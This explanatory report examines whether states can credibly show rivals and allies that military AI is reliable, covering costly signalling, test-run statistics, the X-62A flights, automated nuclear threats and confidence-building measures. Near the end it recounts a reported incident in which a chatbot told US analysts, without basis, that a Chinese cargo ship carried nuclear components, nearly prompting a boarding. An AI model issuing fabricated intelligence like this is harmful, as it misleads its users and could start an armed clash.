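# Can States Credibly Show Rivals and Allies That Their Military AI Is Reliable?

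## What it means to show that a military AI system is reliable

States increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, intelligence analysis and command systems. Other states then have to judge whether those systems work when ordered to and do not act without orders. A rival cares because a faulty system could start a fight that nobody ordered. An ally cares because it may depend on the system for its own defence. Neither can usually inspect it. The owner can describe its testing, but a state with a bad system would describe its testing just as favourably. The difficulty is finding evidence that deserves belief and that the owner can safely reveal.

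An encounter at sea in June 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. A 12-foot uncrewed boat belonging to Seasats, a California company, came within several hundred metres of a Chinese guided-missile destroyer off the Philippine island of Luzon and filmed it. The boat costs about $240,000 and the warship about $1 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026). The destroyer altered course and did not fire. TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* notes that the crew could not tell for certain whose boat it was or why it was there, since anyone can hang up a flag or paint a navy's name on a hull.

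That boat was commercial, and the ship it met had people aboard. But the American and Chinese navies now have uncrewed vessels too. The United States first used drone boats as strike weapons in combat on 12 July 2026, against Iran, TWZ reports. In October, Sutton's *Chinese Mine Warfare Surface Drone (USV)* (2026) described a mine-hunting vessel that the Chinese navy has been exercising, which can sail without a crew and carries a remote weapon station. Suppose an American and a Chinese uncrewed vessel meet in the same waters, with poor radio links home, and each turns towards the other. American officers can see the Chinese vessel's position, speed and lights. They can't readily verify whether a person or a program is steering it, or how close another vessel can come before it fires. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS),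 a Washington think tank, lists both among the things a rival cannot check. Chinese officers can't readily verify these things about the American vessel either.

If a vessel fires, the other side has to decide whether its government intended the attack. Human crews also exceed their orders, but *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, argues that autonomy makes the judgment harder because the act may not match any human's intention. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate over an error by an AI-directed system than over a human error, such as an accidental shoot-down, partly because they want to punish the rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine.

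### Reliability, capability and intention

In this report, reliability means how consistently a system does what its operators intend under stated conditions, including conditions an enemy creates. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary from the US Army War College, describes the usual standard of trust as validated, accurate, robust and repeated results under a system's expected conditions of use. Including enemy-created conditions is important because in war the enemy will help shape the conditions of use through jamming, decoys and deception.

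Pfaff also points out that the idea suits some systems better than others. It suits a classifier that picks out enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check the answer and retrain the model. It works much less well for a system that drafts plans or predicts enemy intentions, because a plan that failed may still have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. Asking a state to prove that its drone boat avoids collisions is therefore a fairly clear request, but it is unclear what proof of reliability would mean for an AI planning assistant at headquarters, even setting secrecy aside.

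Reliability differs from capability, which is what a system can do at its best. A machine learning system can be very capable but unreliable. The 2021 CNAS report describes systems that outperform people in the laboratory and then fail dramatically when the environment changes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, distinguishes two ways people misjudge a technology. They think it works better than it does during "hype periods" and worse than it does during later "trust gaps". He is mainly concerned with a system's own users, but a foreign intelligence service could plausibly make either mistake about another state's system.

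Reliability is also separate from good intentions. A boat that rams a ship exactly when ordered to is reliable, though hostile, and a peaceful government may own an unreliable one that opens fire on a trawler. A harder case is software that follows its rules in a situation nobody foresaw and does something its commander would have forbidden. The 2021 CNAS report does not class this as a malfunction, but it is a failure of reliability under the definition used here, which depends on what the operators intend, not on what the code prescribes.

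Militaries judge reliability through test and evaluation (T&E), the trials and analysis they use to determine whether a system works. Some writers use the term TEVV, which adds verification and validation. For military AI, CNAS (2024) recommends making T&E a continual process that includes testing under real-world conditions, attention to edge cases and failsafe modes, and a plan that specifies when testers will use simulation and how they will validate it.

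Even simple counts of failures involve judgement. In a US Navy exercise called Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, four prototype vessels covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles with crews aboard to step in if necessary. Shephard Media reports that the vessels' masters disabled them 13 times, about once every eight days, and that fewer than half of those interventions were over "actual concerns". The speaker who presented the results remarked that human captains can be over-cautious. Depending on which interventions count as failures, the total is either 13 or at most six. The vessels' owner would probably prefer the lower figure, while a suspicious foreign government would probably use the higher one.

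### Always and never

Nuclear strategists say a dangerous system should *always* work when properly ordered and *never* act without a proper order. In testimony to the US Senate, the political scientist Peter Feaver described the difficulty of meeting both requirements (Feaver 2017, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*). Robust communications and constant training serve "always". Sensors and locks serve "never". The sensors block detonation unless a warhead goes through the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change of a real launch, and the locks leave a stolen weapon inert. Improving one side can damage the other. If a president delegates launch authority to lower commanders in advance, an enemy can no longer disarm the country by killing its leaders, but an unauthorised launch becomes more likely.

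The same choice arises on a smaller scale with the two vessels off Luzon. A navy can serve "always" by programming its boat to continue its mission when the radio link fails, but then nobody can call the boat back if the politicians agree a ceasefire, a danger the 2021 CNAS report raises. If the boat instead holds its fire whenever it loses contact, that serves "never", but the enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link.

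What a state needs to prove about its system depends on the audience. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by convincing it that acting would fail or bring unacceptable costs. This depends mainly on showing that the system will always work when needed, because a threat is weak if the weapon behind it might fail. Reassurance means persuading another state that one will not harm it, by design or by accident. For a rival, this depends mainly on showing that the system will never act when it should not. An ally needs proof of both, because it wants the promised help to arrive and does not want a malfunction to drag it into a war.

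Deterrence also needs some "never", because a weapon that may go off whatever a rival does gives that rival less reason to hold back. Doubt about "always" can make a crisis more dangerous for everyone in it, since, as Feaver notes, others have a powerful incentive to strike first and early if they think a clever first strike could make an arsenal unusable.

Much of the diplomacy of reassurance goes by the name of confidence-building measures (CBMs). These are usually voluntary steps meant to reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding, and they generally fall into four groups:

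- sharing information
- admitting observers or inspectors
- agreeing rules of the road for military operations
- limiting the readiness or activity of forces

The standard naval example is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres and set up regular consultation. The 2021 CNAS report proposed a counterpart for autonomous systems, and in spring 2026 Horowitz was still describing it as something states might do. The report also suggested that states publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular systems can do. A rival would learn something about procedure from this, and the theory of signalling helps in judging whether the rival should believe it.

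### Signals that a bluffer would not send

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too expensive or risky for a sender whose claim is false to imitate. The reasoning comes from the study of threats. Any state gains if others believe its threats, even if it would never carry them out, so words alone don't show which states are bluffing. Sterbenz explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* that the cost has to be high enough that a bluffer would rather not send the signal even if others were going to believe it.

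The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that Fearon's distinction rested on two properties, whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what happens afterwards. These properties combine to give four kinds of signal, two more than Fearon identified. A 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied all four to AI.

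| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later events? | Example from T&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testbeds and other test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Verification of AI systems, sustained year after year |
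| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can recover some of the cost | Building models whose workings testers can interpret |

In the last row, CSET gives investment in more interpretable models as an example of a reducible cost but doesn't explain how it relates to testing. One possible reading is that such a model costs more to build, but a state that tests it seriously recovers some of the money because its engineers find faults faster. A state that never meant to test would have wasted the extra money.

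One weakness of installment costs, which Quek discusses, is that the sender may stop paying them. A government can announce ten years of retesting and cut the budget in the second year, so such a promise may also need to tie the government's hands, perhaps through a law or a public pledge. In Quek's experiments on how people judge the four kinds of cost, all four raised credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. This is mildly encouraging for states that want to reassure each other at low cost.

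The theory does not apply directly to reliability, because it was developed to explain resolve and promises, and CSET likewise asks how states can reveal their *intentions*. Whether a drone boat works is a fact about the boat, not about the state's intentions. An expensive test range costs the same whether the state's AI passes or fails on it, so building one is evidence that the government takes testing seriously but rather weak evidence that the AI passes. To show reliability itself, a state needs a signal that is more damaging to send the worse the system is, such as a public test that the system might fail.

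### A clean test run as a signal

Suppose a state owns one of two systems, a good one that fails in 0.1% of trials or a bad one that fails in 5%. The state knows which one it has, but its rival initially considers the two equally likely. The state then runs 100 independent trials in front of the rival's observers, and the system passes every one.

A good system produces a clean run like this with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. For a bad system the figure is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.006. Bayes' rule, which weighs each possibility by how strongly it predicted the evidence, gives the rival's new belief:

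P(good | clean run) = (0.5 × 0.905) / (0.5 × 0.905 + 0.5 × 0.006) ≈ 0.99

The rival's belief that the system is good rises from 50% to about 99%. Had it started at only 10%, it would still have risen to about 94%. The owner of a bad system also has a strong reason not to attempt the same demonstration, since it would fail in front of foreign observers more than 99 times in 100.

Without observers, the state could run up to 100 such series in secret and publish a clean one if it gets one. The good system will almost always produce a clean series, and the bad system will do so with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0059)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.45. A rival that knows the state could have done this should revise its belief that the system is good to 1 / (1 + 0.45), or about 69%, and the sceptic who started at 10% should rise only to about 20%. The published record shows 100 trials and no failures whether or not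 observers were present. The only difference is whether the rival knows how many other trials took place.

How easily a state can cheat like this depends on how much money and time each trial takes. If the owner of the bad system abandons each series at the first failure, it needs on average about 3,400 trials to get 100 clean ones in a row, against about 105 for the owner of the good system. Firing that many live missiles would be ruinously expensive and hard to hide from satellites. In a simulator, the trials may take only an evening. A state can rule out this kind of cheating by letting observers watch every trial, or by binding itself in advance to publish a particular series, which cryptographic commitments could help to enforce.

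A series of tests without a failure is also evidence only about the kind of failure the testers counted. A hundred successful launches on command are evidence that a weapon will fire when ordered, but not that it will never fire without authorization. The calculation also depends on the failure rate measured on a test range holding in a war, which is a large assumption for AI.

### Four positions

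There are roughly four positions on whether states can credibly demonstrate that their military AI is reliable, and whether they should try. The first is that demonstrated reliability deters attack, because a rival with good evidence that the system works will expect an attack to fail or to bring unacceptable losses. The second is that openness about testing could reassure rivals, giving them less reason to fear an accident or to mistake one for an attack. The third, which opposes both, is that rivals cannot safely be open with each other, because the information that proves a system works may also help an enemy defeat it. The fourth is that cryptography and secure hardware can let a state prove a test result to a rival while keeping the system itself secret.

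## The case that demonstrated reliability deters

A weapon deters only a rival that believes it will work. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, borrows Henry Kissinger's formula, which treats deterrence as the product of capability, will, and the opponent's belief in both, so even a superb weapon adds nothing if the opponent dismisses it.

Military AI seems especially prone to this problem. A satellite can photograph a drone boat but can't show whether the boat's software can tell a destroyer from a ferry. If two navies have the same drone boats but only one has software that works, a rival that can't tell them apart will probably underrate the better navy. That navy could deter the rival more effectively by showing that its AI works. The rival might benefit too, since it would be less likely to start a war it would lose.

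### Why a state can't simply announce its strength

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight. War is costly, so some settlement should usually leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is that leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and incentives to misrepresent it. They may exaggerate their strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

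In Fearon's model, one state chooses how much to take in a dispute and the other decides whether to fight. Letting the second state announce beforehand what it would fight for makes no difference if that state loses nothing by making the announcement, because a weak state would say the same thing as a strong one.

His example of a disagreement about strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about even odds. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how a decade of reform and training had improved their own army.

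Such a disagreement can block a settlement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia put its chance of winning at 90% and Japan put Russia's chance at 50%. Give everything in dispute a value of 1, and let *r* and *j* be the costs of war to Russia and Japan on the same scale. If both sides are indifferent to risk, Russia will accept no less than 0.9 − *r*, and Japan will concede no more than 0.5 + *j*. They can settle only if *r* + *j* is at least 0.4, which means their combined cost of war must be at least 40% of the value in dispute. If something had convinced Russia that its chance was only 60%, a combined cost of 10% would have been enough.

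Japan had no good way to convince Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe a mere claim about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

Fearon also argues that states sometimes fight because war is the only credible way to reveal how strong they are. This may be the best argument for public demonstrations of military AI, because a rival could learn from a test what it would otherwise learn in battle, and both sides could avoid fighting. But a press release about a successful trial isn't enough, because the test has to be a costly signal.

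### When to reveal a secret capability

Japan's difficulty is worse for weapons that stop working once the enemy understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. After a spy ring told the Soviets about the tracking, the United States needed years to regain some of the ability it had lost. A state can hide such a capability, but then it deters nobody. It can claim to have the capability without proving it, but rivals won't believe the claim. If it proves the claim, rivals may learn enough to defeat the capability. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said of the Pentagon's approach, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

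Green and Long suggest deciding case by case whether to reveal a capability, according to whether the state could replace it and whether the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, East German intelligence sources described an American programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems. The programme was hard to replace, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so secrecy was the obvious choice. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about the shooting. Other sources could provide similar intelligence, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and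 Long conclude that states are more likely to signal a capability that they can potentially duplicate and that the rival may be unable to counter.

A trained AI model appears easy to replace. If a rival watches a demonstration and finds a decoy that fools the targeting software, the owner can add examples of the decoy to the training data and produce a new version faster than anyone could rebuild a submarine fleet. But the owner has to notice the problem first, and a rival that finds a good decoy has a strong incentive to save it for a war. Retraining also makes the earlier demonstration less informative, because the model that was demonstrated is no longer the one in service. The owner may therefore have to prove again that the weapon works.

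The risk of countermeasures weakens the case for showing AI. Software can speed up the rival's response as well as the owner's, so a state should not count on its rival adapting as slowly as Washington expected the Soviet air-defence forces to. Green and Long discuss one remedy, which is to reveal what a weapon does while concealing how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but fed them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. The equivalent for AI would be to fly an AI-piloted aircraft in public and keep the model, its training data and its known faults secret.

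Neither of Green and Long's tests accounts for imitation. In their reply in *Correspondence* (2020), Allison and Herzog point to the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a capability to other states. With AI, a successful demonstration shows a doubtful rival that machine learning can fly a fighter in close combat. The rival may then decide that the research is worth funding, and the owner can't undo that by retraining its own system.

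Holmes points out, however, that a weapon kept completely hidden may perform badly, or not at all, because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. A state that wants reliable AI has to run demanding trials anyway, and some of those trials are hard to hide, which strengthens the case for showing some of them.

### The fighter that carried a passenger

War on the Rocks lists speeches, parades, flyovers and leaked press stories among the ways states reveal new weapons. Most of these show only that a weapon exists. The American X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified so that AI can fly it, is the best-known attempt to show publicly that military AI works.

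The aircraft first flew AI-controlled dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, in a programme run by the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights tested a series of related systems, and a rival could not judge the latest version simply by adding them up.

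On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the front seat of an AI-controlled fighter jet. Hatch and Kozaitis write in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* that neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls during several runs against an adversary aircraft. Reporters from two news organisations watched the flight after agreeing to publish nothing until it was over. The Associated Press' *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride* reports that the jet exceeded 550 miles per hour, subjected Kendall to five times the force of gravity and came within 1,000 feet of its opponent. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

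Carrying a passenger makes the demonstration harder to fake. If the AI had flown into the other jet, the Air Force could have lost its civilian head in front of invited journalists, and an official who knew that the system was bad would have been foolish to climb in. Kendall's willingness to fly is therefore stronger evidence than the flight's success. The earlier calculation compared a good system that fails in 0.1% of trials with a bad one that fails in 5%. If a rival considered the two equally likely, one success should raise its confidence that the system is good from 50% to only about 51%. But Kendall might accept one chance in a thousand of dying, and probably not one in twenty.

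The safety pilot weakens even this evidence. If the pilot could rescue the aircraft from 99 failures in 100, the bad system would kill its passenger about once in 2,000 flights. The owner of a bad system might well accept that risk for the publicity.

The passenger's life also depended on the AI flying safely, not on its winning. Officials said the AI "performed well in general" in the 2023 dogfights but declined to give its win/loss ratio, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The Associated Press reported that some versions were already beating human pilots, which is suggestive, but it gave no rate. A rival deciding whether to attack would care much more about the win/loss ratio than about Kendall's safe return.

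The audience for Kendall's flight probably included American pilots and legislators, because the dogfighting programme aimed to increase human trust in autonomous aircraft and he was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes. Deterring foreign rivals may not have been the main purpose, but his prediction after landing that air forces without this technology would fall victim to those that had it also suited a foreign audience.

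The United States has since shown more. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. The following month, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using a sensor that detects aircraft by their heat. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* says mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for AI and combat at longer distances is the next step. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet meant to fight beside crewed ones, has flown alongside F-35s, but *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) says a true demonstration of teamwork is still to come.

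These are more impressive than one ride with a passenger, but even 27 successes in 27 independent attempts would leave plenty of doubt, because the bad system in the example would have about a one-in-four chance of the same record. A state can also rig a demonstration, as American planners prepared to do in missile-defence tests that ended in 1984.

China has also displayed uncrewed weapons. Its military parade in Beijing in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft carried on trucks, from which foreign observers could learn something about the aircraft's size and shape but nothing about how well their software worked. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that there was no indication China had found a way to test AI pilots outside a simulator. Even then, this was weak evidence that China lagged, because a successful secret programme might have left no public trace.

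### Handing a nuclear threat to a machine

A state can also make a threat believable by using AI to give up its power to back down. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to make credible because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. A computer wouldn't factor in that outcome unless it were programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, therefore treat automated launch as an extreme way of tying one's hands, like a driver in a game of chicken throwing out the steering wheel.

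The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War. Once activated, its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and the communications link to the leadership was dead, it passed launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, so Perimeter was only partly automated. The Soviet government also didn't advertise the system at the time, so it couldn't deter rivals who didn't know about it.

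Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom to test whether automation makes a threat more effective. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version they have also confirmed that the system is on.

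The table gives the effect of automating the threat, compared with leaving it in Putin's hands.

| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
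| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The second experiment dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. The MPs didn't see that sentence either. Each MP read both versions of the scenario, in random order, because the sample was small. In the first public sample, automation had no significant effect on how threatening Russia seemed or on support for military spending or nuclear disarmament, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed opinion close to its limit.

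These results only modestly support the idea that automation makes threats credible. MPs are the participants closest to real decision-makers, and automation barely changed their estimate of whether Russia would strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also included a vague threat as a baseline for MPs. Their average estimate was 34.3% for the vague threat, 38.5% for the explicit threat under human control and 39.1% for the automated one, so nearly all of the increase came from making the threat explicit.

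The scenario also assumes that intelligence agencies have confirmed the machine is on, which removes a large practical difficulty. In a real crisis, a leader could announce an automated system and secretly keep a way to stop it. A foreign government can't readily see that a program has no override, the way other drivers can see a steering wheel land in the road. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a test, a demonstration, or public and private statements could help, but these raise the same difficulties as the X-62A.

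### Whether doubt about the machine weakens the threat

These experiments varied who controlled the weapon, so they don't test whether reliable AI deters. Participants were not told in any version how thoroughly Russia had tested its system or how often it failed. A threat can become more credible when a machine takes control, even if the machine is unreliable.

Reliability ought to affect the threat in a fairly simple way. Let *a* be the target's estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike if it crosses the line, and *f* its estimate if it doesn't. If a strike would cost the target *D* and crossing the line is worth *V*, the target should hold back when

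(*a* − *f*) × *D* > *V*

Doubt that the machine will launch when it should lowers *a*, and fear that it will launch by mistake raises *f*. On this account both weaken the threat, so deterrence needs some assurance that the machine will never launch by mistake, as well as assurance that it will always launch when it should.

The first public experiment doesn't fit this account well. Automation raised the average estimate of *a* by 12.3 points and of *f* by just over 13, so the gap between them hardly changed, yet opposition to crossing the line rose. Averages can hide differences between individuals, and the participants may not have reasoned in this way at all. Or they may have thought an accident was likely only while the confrontation lasted. An automated system might mistake a NATO patrol for a strike, for example, but that danger would end if NATO stopped the patrols, so fear of accidents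 would be a further reason to give way. Schwartz and Horowitz make a similar suggestion, drawing on Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance".

The MPs' responses are harder to explain, because automation did not significantly change either of their estimates but still made them less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and so more inclined to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The MPs showed no extra concern about accidents, which Schwartz and Horowitz suggest may be because MPs trust more than the public does that a state would test such a system before using it. If so, the MPs were assuming that Russia's system was reliable without having seen any proof.

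A state that practises nuclear brinkmanship may therefore gain if its rival doubts the machine's reliability, as long as the rival still expects the machine to launch when provoked and can escape the danger by backing down. This weakens the case that demonstrated reliability deters, but mainly for threats of punishment. Most military AI would contribute to denial, which means convincing an attacker that its attack would fail. AI fighters defending an island deter an invasion only to the extent that the invader expects them to shoot down its aircraft, so any doubt about their ability makes the invasion look easier. The case for showing reliability is much stronger for denial, but the state would have to show how often its AI wins, and the Air Force kept that figure secret.

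## The case that openness about testing reassures

Reassuring a rival may require a state to reveal less than deterring one does. Supporters of confidence-building measures argue that even governments preparing to fight each other are worse off if a faulty machine starts a war, so each has a reason to help the other avoid accidents. They think a state can do this by describing how it tests its AI, who has to approve a system and what happens after a failure, without revealing the systems themselves or their test results.

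An American AI tool reportedly came close to causing such an accident in spring 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, retells the incident from a CNN report with four sources. Intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the account is right, better testing of the tool would have served China as well as the United States.

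### Why a rival might skip its tests

In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre worry less about an arms race in AI than about a "race to the bottom" on safety. For example, a navy might cut short trials of its autonomous boats because it hears that a rival is about to field its own. If the rival notices and does the same, both navies end up with boats they would not otherwise have sent to sea.

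Openness could stop this race only under some conditions. The table gives invented payoffs for one navy, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Navy tests fully | 3 | 0 |
| Navy rushes | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the navy's estimate of the chance that its rival tests fully. Full testing is worth 3*p* to the navy on average, and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The navy should test fully whenever *p* is above one half. If the rival can raise *p* from 45% to 55% by being open about its testing, the navy will switch from rushing to full testing. The rival gains too, because it no longer faces a badly tested fleet.

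Suppose instead that rushing while the rival is still testing is worth 4 rather than 2, perhaps because the navy could win a war in that time. Rushing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* for any *p*, so openness achieves nothing. Much of the dispute between the confidence-building school and its critics is about the size of that advantage.

Horowitz and Scharre give a reason to think the pressure to rush is usually modest. Militaries want weapons that work, so testing is part of building an effective force, and in peacetime the delay has little downside. They accept that the pressure is highest just before and during wars. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven technologies into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured before the war ended. States would therefore probably have to adopt these measures well before a crisis.

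### Four ways to be open about testing

In the 2021 report, Horowitz and Scharre put forward four measures on testing for discussion, without advocating any of them. The simplest is for ministers and generals to say in public that military AI needs demanding testing and evaluation. Such statements carry more weight, they write, when the government also invests heavily in test institutions, and officials can cite them in arguments inside the bureaucracy. But a careless state can make the same statements just as easily, so they should hardly change a rival's mind.

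Horowitz and Scharre compare their proposal for publishing test and evaluation procedures to legal weapons reviews, in which a military checks whether a new weapon would break the law of war. The United States promotes stringent reviews and is open about having a process for them, but it doesn't share its reviews of specific weapons.

The comparison shows that a government can disclose its process without disclosing the results, but it is less clear how much this reassures anyone. A foreign lawyer who reads about the American process already knows roughly what standard the weapon has to meet, because the law of war applies to other states too. But each military sets its own pass mark for reliability, and a drone boat that misidentifies one vessel in ten could still pass a procedure that calls for "rigorous testing". Publishing the pass mark would help, but it would also reveal something about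 how well the system works.

Even weak evidence could be enough, though. Suppose 90% of careful states would publish a respectable procedure, and so would 60% of careless ones, since writing it is cheap. A rival that put the chance of a careful state at 45% should raise it to

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.6) ≈ 0.55

In the first version of the race, that is just enough to persuade the rival to finish its own tests. A rival that started at 20% would rise only to about 27% and still rush. Published procedures are therefore likely to help most between states that already partly trust each other.

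States could also agree on international standards for test and evaluation, building on civilian ones. Horowitz and Scharre concede that nobody could enforce or verify them, but like-minded states would have a common reference point. For example, two navies that define failure the same way could compare their claims.

The last measure is joint civilian research on AI safety, modeled on the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975, in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Joint research would reveal nothing about any particular weapon and would mainly serve to get the two sides used to working together. All four measures have the drawback that a rival with better testing may end up with better weapons.

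### Behaviour that a rival can watch

Horowitz and Scharre's proposed "international autonomous incidents agreement" relies less on trust, because a rival can see what a drone boat does even if it can't inspect the boat's code. Suppose the United States and China agreed that an uncrewed vessel must stay at least 500 metres from a warship and must not fire unless someone fires on it first. Chinese officers off Luzon could then see for themselves whether American boats followed the rules.

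Such a record would be better evidence than most published test results. The Chinese navy would see every encounter it took part in and could start some of them itself, so the Americans couldn't discard the bad ones. A boat that broke the rules in 5% of encounters would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 without a violation. But the record would mainly be evidence about what the boat never does, and only in peacetime. A software update could make the record out of date, and the boat might follow quite different rules in a war.

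Ideally, breaking the rules would go against a state's own interests. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a state announcing that its autonomous vessels will return fire but will not fire first. If every state adopted this "shoot-second posture", none of their vessels should start a fight. An agreement could also include notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultation between militaries and perhaps a hotline.

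Similar rules have a mixed record. In the early twentieth century, states tried to apply prize law, the old rules for stopping and seizing ships, to submarines. A submarine that surfaced to comply exposed itself to attack, and the First World War ended in unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued. Still, in February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, advocated confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example.

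States could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that signal how much autonomy they have. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. But the pilot is showing real missiles, while a navy can put an "autonomous" light on a boat that a person is steering, perhaps to make others keep their distance or to blame the software for a deliberate collision. Even an accurate light could mislead, because many systems switch between modes, and operators have sometimes misunderstood the autonomy of their own equipment.

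These proposals differ a good deal in how much a rival could learn from them about reliability.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | Evidence of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements about T&E | That leaders want to appear careful | Almost none |
| Published T&E procedures | What the tests should involve | Weak |
| Common T&E standards | What both sides mean by adequate testing | None unless someone checks compliance |
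| Shared civilian research | Methods for making AI safer | None about any weapon |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | How the other side's drones behave in encounters | Moderate, mainly for "never" |
| Markings | What the owner chooses to display | Weak |
| Hotline | What the other side says about an incident | Almost none |

A hotline may still prevent a war. If an American boat fires by mistake, an early call from Washington could persuade Beijing to wait. But Beijing would have to take Washington's word that it was a mistake, and would be more willing to do so if it already had evidence about how the boat behaves.

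### Twenty-two practices

Experts from rival states have agreed on what good testing looks like. In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper after nearly two years of Track 2 dialogue, or talks between people who do not speak for their governments. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the result, a list of 22 practices.

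The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, covers a system's whole life. It recommends that militaries retest a system before every move to a new operational environment. Red teams, whose job is to attack the design, should look for errors that nobody anticipated. Where a system includes generative AI, testers should keep errors in weapon control and critical decision support within "negligible limits" and specify those limits clearly. That practice would probably cover a chatbot whose reports can lead special forces to board a foreign ship.

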